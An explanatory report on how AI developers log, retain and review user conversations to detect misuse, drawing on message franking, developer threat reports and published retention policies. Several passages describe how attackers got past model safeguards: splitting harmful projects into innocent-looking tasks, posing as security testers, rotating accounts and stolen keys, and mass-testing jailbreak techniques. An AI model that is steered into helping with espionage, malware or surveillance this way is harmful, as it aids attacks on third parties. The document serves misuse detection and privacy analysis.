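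4. If Bob reports the message, his phone sends *m*, *k*, *x* and *R* to Facebook, which recalculates both codes. If the result matches *R*, the message is the one that Alice's phone sent.

Bob can report any abuse he receives from Alice, because his phone would reject a message with a false *T*. He cannot invent a message from Alice, because he would need *K* to produce a matching *R*. *SoK* (2023), a review of content moderation under end-to-end encryption, calls these two properties sender binding and receiver binding.

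The random key *k* protects Alice from Facebook. If *T* were a plain hash of the message, Facebook could hash common short messages such as "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart formally defined message franking in 2017. *SoK* (2022), another review, explains that they described a type of encryption in which a small part of the encrypted message also serves as the commitment. The server has to tag only that small part, even if the message is long.

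The review also describes an attack that made reports of abusive attachments fail. With some encryption methods, a sender can make one encrypted file that opens as a different picture under each of two keys. The recipient might then see an abusive picture while the company checking the report sees a harmless one. A franking scheme therefore has to commit the sender to attachments as firmly as to text.

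Franking also makes it harder for senders to deny what they wrote. In an ordinary encrypted chat, Alice can plausibly deny having written a message, because Bob can't prove to anyone else that she did. With franking, she can no longer plausibly deny it to the company, though she still can to people who don't have the company's key.

nadim.computer's *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) argues on such grounds that franking is really a way to trace messages, presented as abuse reporting. *Outside Looking In* (2022) sees no breach of end-to-end encryption, because the recipient was part of the conversation and chooses to reveal the message. The second view seems right for the basic design. The company learns the content of nothing that Bob does not report, and the tag identifies only the person who sent him the message, who may not be the one who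 first wrote it.

A single genuine message can still mislead. If Alice writes "I'm going to kill you" after Bob spoils the end of a film, Bob could report her message without his own. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) extends verification from individual messages, which earlier schemes covered, to whole conversations. More context makes a report fairer, but it also reveals more, including things unrelated to the complaint.

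Some encrypted messengers don't offer franking. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later drew on Secret Conversations when it developed encryption for the rest of Messenger, according to its *Building end to end security for Messenger* (2023).

### Carrying a message and answering one

In the messenger model, user reports come closest to replacing a log of content. Providers rated them highly in Riana Pfefferkorn's survey, but those ratings were judgments, not counts of the abuse each method found.

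The survey's three exceptions suggest where user reports fall short. People who trade child sexual abuse imagery usually do so willingly, and the child in the picture is not in the conversation to report it. A child whom an adult is exploiting through messages may be too frightened to report it. Spam was the third exception, perhaps because a spammer can reach thousands of people before enough of them report it.

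Misuse of an AI model often resembles the trade in imagery, in that the victim is outside the conversation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to read his former partner's messages without her noticing. She may never find out that he asked. The only other party to the conversation is the model, which the developer runs.

The developer also has more responsibility for the exchange than a messenger's operator does. When a user sends a threat over Signal, Signal only delivers it. A model that explains how to hide tracking software on a phone has supplied part of the means for abuse, so its developer has a stronger reason to check what the model writes.

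End-to-end encryption would not put the developer in Signal's position either. *SoK* (2023) notes that user reporting suits encrypted messengers because the server receives no new information until someone in the conversation makes a report. When someone talks to a hosted AI model, however, the developer's computer is one end of the conversation. It must normally process readable text to produce an answer, although isolated hardware can limit who else sees that text.

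Franking could still help when the user is the one harmed. A developer could use a secret key to tag each exchange, send the tag to the user's device and delete the text. If the chatbot had given dangerous medical advice, the user could submit the saved conversation, and the developer could confirm that it was genuine without having stored it. The man in the example would have no reason to submit his conversation.

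People who want developers to store less can reply that many users treat a chatbot as a private notebook, where they draft letters they may never send or try to make sense of a diagnosis. Nobody inspects notebooks in case one contains a plan for a crime. On this view, the absence of a victim is a reason for more privacy, because someone who writes about wanting to hurt a colleague has not hurt anyone, and a novelist might type the same words. Users who expect a stranger to read what they write may also stop asking for help with the things that trouble them most.

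But a model, unlike a notebook, can answer, so the comparison works well for a person who asks it to tidy up a diary entry and much less well for one who asks for expertise they lack, such as how to get into someone else's phone. A developer cannot tell these uses apart unless at least some software examines the text. The notebook argument is therefore a better reason for limiting what the developer stores and what its staff can read than for running no checks at all.

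## What detecting misuse of an AI model requires from a log

A developer that checks what people write to a model still has to decide what to keep afterward. The choice depends on the misuse it is looking for, because some kinds show up in connection records and others only when someone compares many conversations.

| Least data that can reveal the misuse | Typical misuse | What the data must show |
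|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Mass sign-ups, stolen credentials, bulk copying of a model's replies | Unusual volume, timing, payments or network addresses |
| One exchange | An openly prohibited request | What the user asked for |
| Several exchanges by one account | A harmful project split into ordinary-looking tasks | How the tasks fit together |
| Many accounts | A project or campaign spread over separate accounts | Which accounts belong together |

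Developers' threat reports contain cases of each kind. The longest report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind is.

### Misuse that metadata can reveal

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's replies. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look strange for a single account.

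The accounts looked much more suspicious together than individually. Those that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic linked the campaigns to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and details of the servers involved, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also used request metadata to trace some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, so a log without content can still identify people.

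Metadata was not enough to show what the accounts were for, since a popular app also sends heavy, regular traffic. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt seems harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. A developer can still close an account for using a false identity or stolen card without knowing what the account was for.

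Stolen credentials are harder to spot. An API key is a code that identifies a customer to the developer's servers, so a thief who uses one looks like the customer. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed. A sudden change in a customer's address, hours or volume might expose a careless thief, but the hacktivist switched between keys to blend in with the owners' traffic.

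### Misuse that one exchange can reveal

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier needed only the text of the request to block it. Reviewers then noticed that the work was meant to take place at a military research institute, and Anthropic opened a wider investigation even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

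Most requests are less clear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text, changing code or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. In one case, after the model refused a Russian-speaking developer's direct requests for malicious software, the developer asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere.

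### Misuse that several exchanges can reveal

A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used one Claude account to find goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Most requests were for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. The account also wrote briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A single briefing would have revealed the scheme, but someone who saw only the price enquiries would have had to compare several to become suspicious.

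The best-known example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and its operators told Claude that they were testing clients' defences. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, which used more than one account, and banning accounts as it found them.

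Some of the evidence was metadata. Investigators used the speed, volume and pattern of requests to estimate that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At the attack's peak, the group sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. It also sent Claude much more data than it got back as text, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. An access log that recorded the size of each request and reply could have shown all of this. But to distinguish the attack from a large, legitimate security test, investigators needed to know what the tasks were and whom they targeted.

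### Misuse that appears only across accounts

In a case that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the June edition of its threat report, credits a "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain what linked the accounts. The text of the conversations probably helped link them, because they were about the same program and included its error messages.

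In other cases, metadata supplied part of the link. OpenAI found a group of Korean-language accounts that were active in the same narrow periods, each working on a different technical task. In a separate Chinese-language group, someone had registered an account with an email address that had reportedly sent fraudulent messages. OpenAI could have noticed both facts without reading a conversation, but it needed the content to see what the accounts were doing.

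An AI developer can also miss deception even if it reads every conversation. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of its AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and Anthropic says the deception could not be seen in any of the exchanges. Its investigators could detect the fraud because they also had the studio's developer documentation and information about how the apps worked.

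Some evidence of misuse lies outside the developer's service. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that investigators matched text and images that ChatGPT had produced with posts by fake accounts on X. They also read work reports, uploaded by the operators for editing, that described how to make social media accounts look genuine. A log of times and message lengths would not have contained the text and images or the work reports.

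### Whether comparing requests means keeping the text

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some attacks are visible only across several requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, but that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention assess each interaction separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

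The two companies disagree about whether the developer's staff need access to the text. OpenAI wants software to compare the conversations and send the company only a safety signal, a short alert that gives details such as category and severity but no content. In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called 30 days of retention essential, even though it expected the rule to be unpopular with customers and to put its business at risk. Its willingness to risk losing customers suggests that it sincerely believes this, but is little evidence of how much the stored data helps.

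Neither Anthropic's page on the 30-day rule nor OpenAI's announcement compares the detection rates of the two approaches. The nearest figure comes from an Iranian case in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. This supports the claim that splitting a project helps to hide it, but doesn't measure how many split projects a stored log would catch. A fair test would also need to keep the false alarm rate the same for both approaches, because any monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more people.

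Several related requests can be more informative than one, and how many a system has available depends on how long it keeps them. If an attacker sends 60 related requests spread evenly over 90 days, then on the last day a system with a 30-day retention period holds about 20 of them, and a system that deletes each request after processing it holds one.

Now suppose that a classifier marks 30% of the attacker's requests as mildly suspicious, along with 5% of the requests from ordinary accounts that are equally active. If each mark is independent of the others, this is what each system could conclude on the last day:

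| Requests still on record | Marks needed for an alert | Chance of flagging the attacker | Chance of flagging an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 10 | 99% | 0.07% |

If the system with no memory raised an alert at every suspicious request, it would almost certainly flag the attacker at some point in the 90 days, but it would also flag about 95% of the ordinary accounts. A system with a longer record can ignore occasional suspicious requests and still detect someone who keeps making them.

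None of these systems has to store the text. For each request, the developer needs only a yes-or-no mark, the date and a pseudonym that stays the same for the whole period. It could delete the conversations immediately or after 30 days, and keep the marks for 90 days.

An attacker who knows the retention period can also slow down. If the same 60 requests were spread over a year, a 30-day record would hold about five of them. But slowing down has drawbacks for the attacker, especially in a campaign like the one in 2025 that depended on several requests per second.

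If the ordinary user is a security engineer, her job may lead her to send suspicious-looking requests as often as the attacker does. Their marks then can't be told apart, however long the marks are kept. Permission to test the systems she asks about is what distinguishes her from the attacker, but a mark doesn't record it and even her conversations may not prove it.

Pseudonyms also cause problems if each one stands for an account. The ScopeCreep developer would have had a new pseudonym for every conversation, so marks would not have accumulated under any of them. A thief using a stolen key would share a pseudonym with the customer. Anthropic also found an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Counting marks on that account could have made several people with ordinary habits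 look like one dangerous person. To correct these errors, an AI developer needs other links, such as payment details, network addresses or similarities between prompts, and each of these makes the record more revealing.

A log's designers must also decide which features to keep. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. From a summary of each account's activity, they matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This shows that analysts can learn a good deal from derived records, at least after someone has examined the original activity.

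But if Anthropic had kept only a list of techniques, the most dangerous actor, the espionage group, would have looked fairly ordinary. It received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The group stood out because its software chained the techniques together with little human involvement, which the catalogue had no entry for. The study included only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so it can't show how well any of these features would separate attackers from the public.

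On this evidence, a developer has to store some data to find attacks spread over several requests, but that data need not include text if the developer already knows which pattern to count. The case for keeping text is stronger when investigators have to confirm an alert or look back for a pattern that nobody had thought to record.

### Rare misuse and the pressure for human review

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. A classifier that detects 99% of the harmful conversations will flag 99 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will produce about 10,000 false alerts, so only about one alert in a hundred will be correct.

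A developer that banned every flagged user automatically would therefore punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. It could raise the threshold, but then it would miss more harmful conversations. It could instead have people read the alerts before it acts. At five minutes per alert, this would take about 840 hours, or a full working week for 21 people.

A second automated check could reduce the number of conversations reviewers have to read. If it kept 99% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would be left with about 98 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones. But this only works if the two checks make different mistakes. Both may flag a thriller writer's scene about a poisoning for the same reason.

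The innocent people among the 10,000 are more likely than other users to be nurses asking about overdoses, security engineers studying malicious programs or people writing about violence they have suffered. Human review protects them from an unfair ban, but a stranger reads some of their most sensitive conversations. If one conversation isn't enough to clear them, the reviewer may want to see earlier ones too. Stored context can therefore reduce the number of people a system wrongly flags while exposing more about each person it does flag.

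Investigations can expose people who were never suspected. In the dating-app case, some of the exchanges Anthropic sampled came from victims who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had been secretly sending some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, had included internal code and working login credentials. The engineer had no way of knowing that the conversation would reach Anthropic or its investigators.

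Broad searches have a similar drawback. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts in biology. Some had notable potential for misuse, but most were ordinary civilian science.

### What blocking can do without a log

A classifier can block a request before the model answers, then discard both the request and its score. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic blocks requests for prohibited cyber activity, such as developing ransomware, on its most capable models. Blocking is better than later review for a request that is dangerous by itself, because a reviewer cannot take back an answer the user already has. It also works for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers and doesn't require an employee to read anything.

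If a system keeps no record of past attempts, it handles each one as if it were the first, and an attacker can try as often as they like. One AI company that was trying to copy Claude's reasoning sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the company used them in a larger campaign. Even a filter that stopped 99.9% of 12,000 attempts would let about 12 through. A count of rejected requests per account could have triggered an alert long before the testing ended, and the developer could keep that count without storing the prompts.

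Blocking can also send a determined user elsewhere. When Anthropic investigated the blocked grant application, it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. The platform used a ZDR service to hide their requests, and its developers had built a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A developer that had blocked the application and kept no record would have prevented one answer without learning about the platform. Anthropic did investigate and banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

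Without a log, a developer also can't make much use of outside tips. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group. Tips like this usually concern past activity. A developer that has deleted the conversations can watch for the suspect's next request, but can't find out what the model has already helped them do.

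Appeals are difficult for the same reason. Suppose a classifier blocks a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose and suspends the account. If the developer has kept only "self-harm, high", a reviewer can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake. OpenAI proposes that business customers investigate alerts in their own systems and choose whether to share the relevant content. The customer must then have a copy of the conversation, and the developer needs a way to check that nobody has edited it. A code like the ones Facebook used to verify reported messages could provide that check.

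Evidence of what a classifier missed is the hardest thing to replace without a log. A developer can learn about false alarms from users who complain, but people who got away with misuse don't report it. In one surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening, and Anthropic is using the findings to develop new safeguards and train its models. A developer with no log could test its classifiers on invented attacks and on conversations that users volunteer, but these are unlikely to include methods that real attackers are using successfully and that nobody at the company has thought of.

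## How long AI developers keep conversations, and who may read them

OpenAI and Anthropic both normally keep text sent through their APIs for 30 days. They can keep a conversation much longer if a user saves it, a classifier flags it or the company decides it still needs it.

### The published rules

The table shows the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of December 2026. The terms for Anthropic's business customers come from its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and those for Gemini, Google's chatbot, come from the May 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google's entries cover only consumers, because people who use Gemini through work or school may have different terms.

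| Service | Ordinary conversations | Deleted or temporary chats | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Chats it needs for security or legal reasons |
| API (OpenAI) | Abuse-monitoring logs, including classifier scores: up to 30 days | Saved assistant threads: 30 days after deletion | Logs it needs by law or to prevent harm |
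| Claude for consumers (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them | Deleted chats: up to 30 days | Flagged text: 2 years. Scores: 7 years. Feedback: 5 years. Training copies without the user's name: 5 years |
| Claude for business teams (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Flagged text: 2 years. Scores: 7 years. Feedback: 5 years |
| API, most models (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Not applicable | As for business teams |
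| API, Covered Models (Anthropic) | At least 30 days | Not applicable | Text under a safety investigation or a legal duty |
| Gemini apps (Google) | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chats: 72 hours | Chats that people have reviewed: 3 years. Some data for security and abuse prevention |

For an API request, the 30 days start when the request arrives, but in a chat product they start when the user deletes the chat. If someone talks to Claude in January 2026 and deletes the chat in December 2027, the text may stay on Anthropic's systems until January 2028, two years after the conversation.

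A 30-day retention period can be a maximum or a minimum. Anthropic deletes most API text within 30 days, but it keeps text from Covered Models for at least 30 days and then deletes it automatically, with no stated deadline.

OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log when a business uses its API to transcribe or translate a recording. A company could therefore transcribe a board meeting without OpenAI storing the words. But if the company then asked a model to summarise the transcript, OpenAI could keep the whole transcript for 30 days.

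The retention period determines how much a thief could steal at one time. A business that sends 10,000 requests a day would have about 300,000 of them in a 30-day log and about 30,000 in a 72-hour log.

Google uses the copies it keeps for 72 hours to answer the user, with the last 24 hours of chat as context, and to protect its users and the public. Three days of text would be enough to catch best-of-N jailbreaking carried out in one afternoon, but not a month-long campaign, unless Google also kept other records under its exception for abuse prevention.

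### How exceptions extend the 30 days

OpenAI may keep API logs for more than 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or anyone else from harm. OpenAI itself decides what is reasonably necessary, and it sets no maximum period.

Some exception like this is reasonable. If OpenAI discovers on day 29 that an account has been preparing an attack on a hospital, automatic deletion would destroy the evidence a day later. But the same wording could cover many more conversations, and the users who wrote them would probably never find out.

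Anthropic specifies how long it may keep flagged conversations. Suppose a nurse uses a clinic's software to ask Claude about a lethal dose on 1 March 2026, and a classifier wrongly flags the question. Anthropic would normally delete the text by the end of March, but because of the flag it may keep the text until about March 2028 and the classifier's scores until about March 2033. For the last five years, Anthropic would have the scores but not the text needed to check them.

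A classifier can start the two-year retention period without anyone confirming a violation. Since most alerts are false when misuse is rare, most of the conversations kept for two years could be innocent. Anthropic does not say whether a chat returns to the 30-day schedule after a reviewer clears it. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep chats for as long as it needs them to combat violations, which could be longer than two years.

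Google keeps chats longer if humans review them. It disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, then keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years. Disconnecting the chats protects the user's identity from the reviewers, but it also means that the user can't have the copies deleted, even by deleting their history.

OpenAI may also start storing some requests from a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) terms. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, it may withdraw models from those terms if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep requests that its classifiers flag and have people read them, while the customer's other requests stay under the old terms.

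OpenAI must first give written notice, which is fair to an honest business whose employee or stolen key is causing the trouble. But if the business itself is responsible, it learns from the notice that it should move to another provider.

### The dispute over Covered Models

Anthropic's rule for Covered Models applied to every customer of those models, whether or not the company suspected them of anything. It took effect on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available. Only approved partners can use Mythos.

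According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, published the next day, the requirement overrode existing ZDR contracts for any traffic sent to the new models, and customers could not opt out. The requirement also applied when customers used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says the stored data stays in the cloud provider's environment on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform.

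Customers could limit the effect by dividing up their work. For example, a bank could switch on storage in the workspace where its programmers used Fable, and keep ZDR in another where staff used an older model to handle customer accounts. On Microsoft's cloud, this required a separate subscription.

Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks can be seen only by looking across many requests. In September it added that criminals had stolen business customers' credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. This argument should appeal to those customers, since a thief with a bank's API key can run up the bank's bill and attack others in its name. Anthropic also denied that it wanted the data for training, and said it had never trained on business data without explicit permission.

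Some customers supported the rule publicly. On the first day, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* quoted approving statements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Anthropic chose the quotations, so they aren't evidence of how most customers felt.

In August, Anthropic admitted in a risk report that the rule could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". According to Axios, OpenAI announced about a week later that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor for misuse across conversations while keeping ZDR. OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, was therefore offering ZDR to the same customers Anthropic had just withdrawn it from.

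The objections came mainly from regulated industries. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted their internal use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts the storage of personal data but does not forbid it, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too broad.

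Anthropic describes the complaints more specifically, based on discussions with more than 100 customers. If a company adds another firm that stores sensitive data, it has to notify its own customers and update their contracts. Some customers must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. They accepted that a person should check alerts but wanted one of their own employees to do it.

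These complaints are mostly about who holds and reads the data. A shorter retention period would have done little to address them, because a law firm that can't show a client's documents to outsiders has the same problem whether the developer keeps them for one day or thirty.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored conversations into the customer's own cloud storage for automated monitoring. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). Stripe, whose security chief had praised the June rule, welcomed the chance to keep the logs in its own environment.

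Thirty days remained the default for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, contrary to Willing's description of Anthropic dropping the requirement for them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* names only the Fable models in the temporary ZDR offer. In November, Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the Covered Models and extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The terms in December 2026 are as follows.

| Customer | Rule |
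|---|---|
| Consumers | The ordinary consumer terms, which already included storage |
| Businesses using a Covered Model | At least 30 days' storage by default |
| Eligible businesses using Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Temporary ZDR for their own internal applications |
| Businesses using other Claude models | Their existing terms, including ZDR if they have it |

Anthropic can change or withdraw the temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse. Its real-time classifiers still check every request. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the company intends for eligible customers to move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta testing in late November.

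The temporary offer weakens the claim that storage is essential, because Anthropic can apparently go several months without it for selected businesses. Anthropic could reply that it chooses who is eligible and that a company's internal applications are less risky than a service open to the public. This is a reasonable answer about the customer's own conduct, but it doesn't address stolen credentials. A thief using an eligible bank's key would be as hard to detect as before June.

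### Who can read a stored conversation

Anthropic states that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it keeps under the rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something. Anthropic logs every access, and the reviewers cannot alter or suppress the log. Eligible organisations can also add an encryption key that they control (a customer-managed key) and receive records of access to their data.

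Anthropic has changed its description of these controls since the first day.

| Subject | Anthropic, 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, current version |
|---|---|---|
| When reviewers may read a conversation | After a flag for potential serious harm, or when the customer asks in writing | Through a controlled route, for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' software | Prevents export, copying and downloading | No statement |
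| Reasons to keep text after 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | An automated flag or a legal duty |
| Technical details | A white paper | No white paper mentioned |

The newer wording gives Anthropic more freedom. "For example" allows for reasons other than a flag, and "potential harm" covers more than "potential serious harm". Anthropic may still prevent reviewers from copying text, but it no longer promises this on the page.

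The change in the reasons for longer storage could affect more people, because a classifier can flag thousands of conversations without anyone looking at them, whereas someone has to decide to open an investigation. Anthropic's pages are now inconsistent on this, since its list of Covered Models still gives a safety investigation as the reason for longer storage. A customer who wants the narrower rule would be wise to have it written into the contract.

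Anthropic describes these controls only for business customers that had zero data retention (ZDR) and now have to accept storage, so consumers can't assume the same limits apply to their chats.

Google tells consumers more directly that people may read their chats. Human reviewers, some of whom work for other companies, read a subset of chats to improve Google's services and deal with violations of its rules. Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. If users turn off the setting that saves their activity, Google leaves their future chats out of reviews meant to improve its services, unless they send feedback. People may still read those chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

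Turning the setting off therefore protects users less than it might seem to. Suppose a teenager turns it off before asking Gemini about an eating disorder. Google would not use the chat to train its models and would normally delete it after three days, but a reviewer could still read it in the meantime if it raised a safety concern.

OpenAI's rules for human review depend on the business customer's arrangement. Under Safety Retention, people may read flagged requests. In another version, OpenAI encrypts the stored content and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Even under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a person examines images that may show child sexual abuse.

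### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can compare old and new versions of a company's published policy, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it. For example, a customer can confirm that OpenAI's API no longer returns a saved reply after its expiry date, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI has also deleted the copy in its abuse-monitoring log.

Anthropic's access log could provide better evidence, depending on who can inspect it. An eligible business that receives access records might notice that someone had opened its conversations on a day when it had no security alerts. The business would still have to trust that the records were complete. Anthropic promises that reviewers can't change the log, but that promise doesn't cover other employees.

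A company can reduce the trust this requires by including in each log entry a hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. But a company that controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the hashes that follow. To rule this out, it could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day, and the auditor could later check that the earlier entries had not changed. Anthropic does not say in its published policy whether it does anything like this.

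Early versions of the policy referred readers to the white paper for the threat model (the kinds of attack the controls should withstand). Such a document would help a security team judge the design, but only an inspection could show whether Anthropic had built the system as described.

Customers who keep the conversations in their own storage can check for themselves which files exist, who has opened them and when they expire. They can't check whether the provider still has a copy, and according to Pogorelec, the assurance that it doesn't comes from Anthropic.

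A legal demand could test an AI developer's promises, as subpoenas have tested Signal's. If a court ordered a developer to produce an API request from three months earlier and the developer had nothing, that would be good evidence of deletion, but only for that customer. The results would be harder to interpret than Signal's because an AI developer's rules have so many exceptions. If the developer did produce the text, it might have broken its promise, or it might have kept the request because it was flagged.

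Thirty days is short by the standards of web logs, but the CNIL's range of six months to a year is meant for logs with little content. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for seven years, more than twice the three years that the CNIL considers reasonable even for logs used to check on staff. Signal has no message text to delete or flagged messages to keep for longer.

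## Keeping less than the full conversation: redaction, pseudonyms, scores and group summaries

A retention period limits how long a thief, a court or an employee can get hold of a conversation. A developer can also store less than the full text, which limits what any of them would learn from it. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| What the developer keeps | Misuse it can still reveal | Main weakness |
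|---|---|---|
| Text with names, addresses and similar details masked | Requests that are harmful in themselves | The rest of the text may identify the author, and the masking may hide the target |
| Text under a pseudonym that changes | Patterns that fit within the life of one code | A user's wording can link the codes again |
| Classifier scores under a pseudonym | Repeated suspicious requests | Nobody can check whether a score was right |
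| Summaries of groups of similar conversations | The same activity in many conversations | Rare misuse disappears, and a summary names no account |

### Masking names and numbers

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small AI model that finds personal details in text so that other software can mask them. It can run on a laptop, so a company can mask a text before sending it anywhere. The model processes the text in one pass and labels each token that belongs to one of eight categories: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's example, masking removes the names, phone number and launch date from a work email, but a reader can still tell that it is about a product rollout in the second quarter.

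According to OpenAI's model card (2026), the filter caught 98.1% of the personal details in a large benchmark of synthetic text (its recall), and 96.8% of the text it masked was personal (its precision). OpenAI calculated both figures after correcting errors in the benchmark's labels. Recall matters more for privacy, because a single missed name can identify the author.

Small error rates add up in a long conversation. If the filter catches each identifier with probability *p*, and misses are independent, the chance of catching all *n* identifiers in a text is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 97% recall and 20 identifiers, that is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 54%.

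| Recall | Text with 1 identifier | Text with 5 | Text with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.1% (OpenAI's main benchmark) | 98% | 91% | 68% |
| 97% | 97% | 86% | 54% |
| 79.5% (medical and legal questions) | 80% | 32% | 1% |

These are rough estimates, partly because OpenAI measured recall per token rather than per identifier. Misses also tend to cluster. A filter that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it all 20 times, so fewer texts would contain mistakes, but each of those would contain more.

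The last row uses OpenAI's result on synthetic medical and legal questions. Recall rose to 96% after OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, so a developer that wants to redact medical chats should first train the filter on similar text.

Recall also depends heavily on context. In another of OpenAI's tests, it was 86% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the detail, and 58% when the detail stood alone. For postal addresses without such a phrase, it was 21%, so someone who pastes a bare list of addresses into a chatbot would get little protection.

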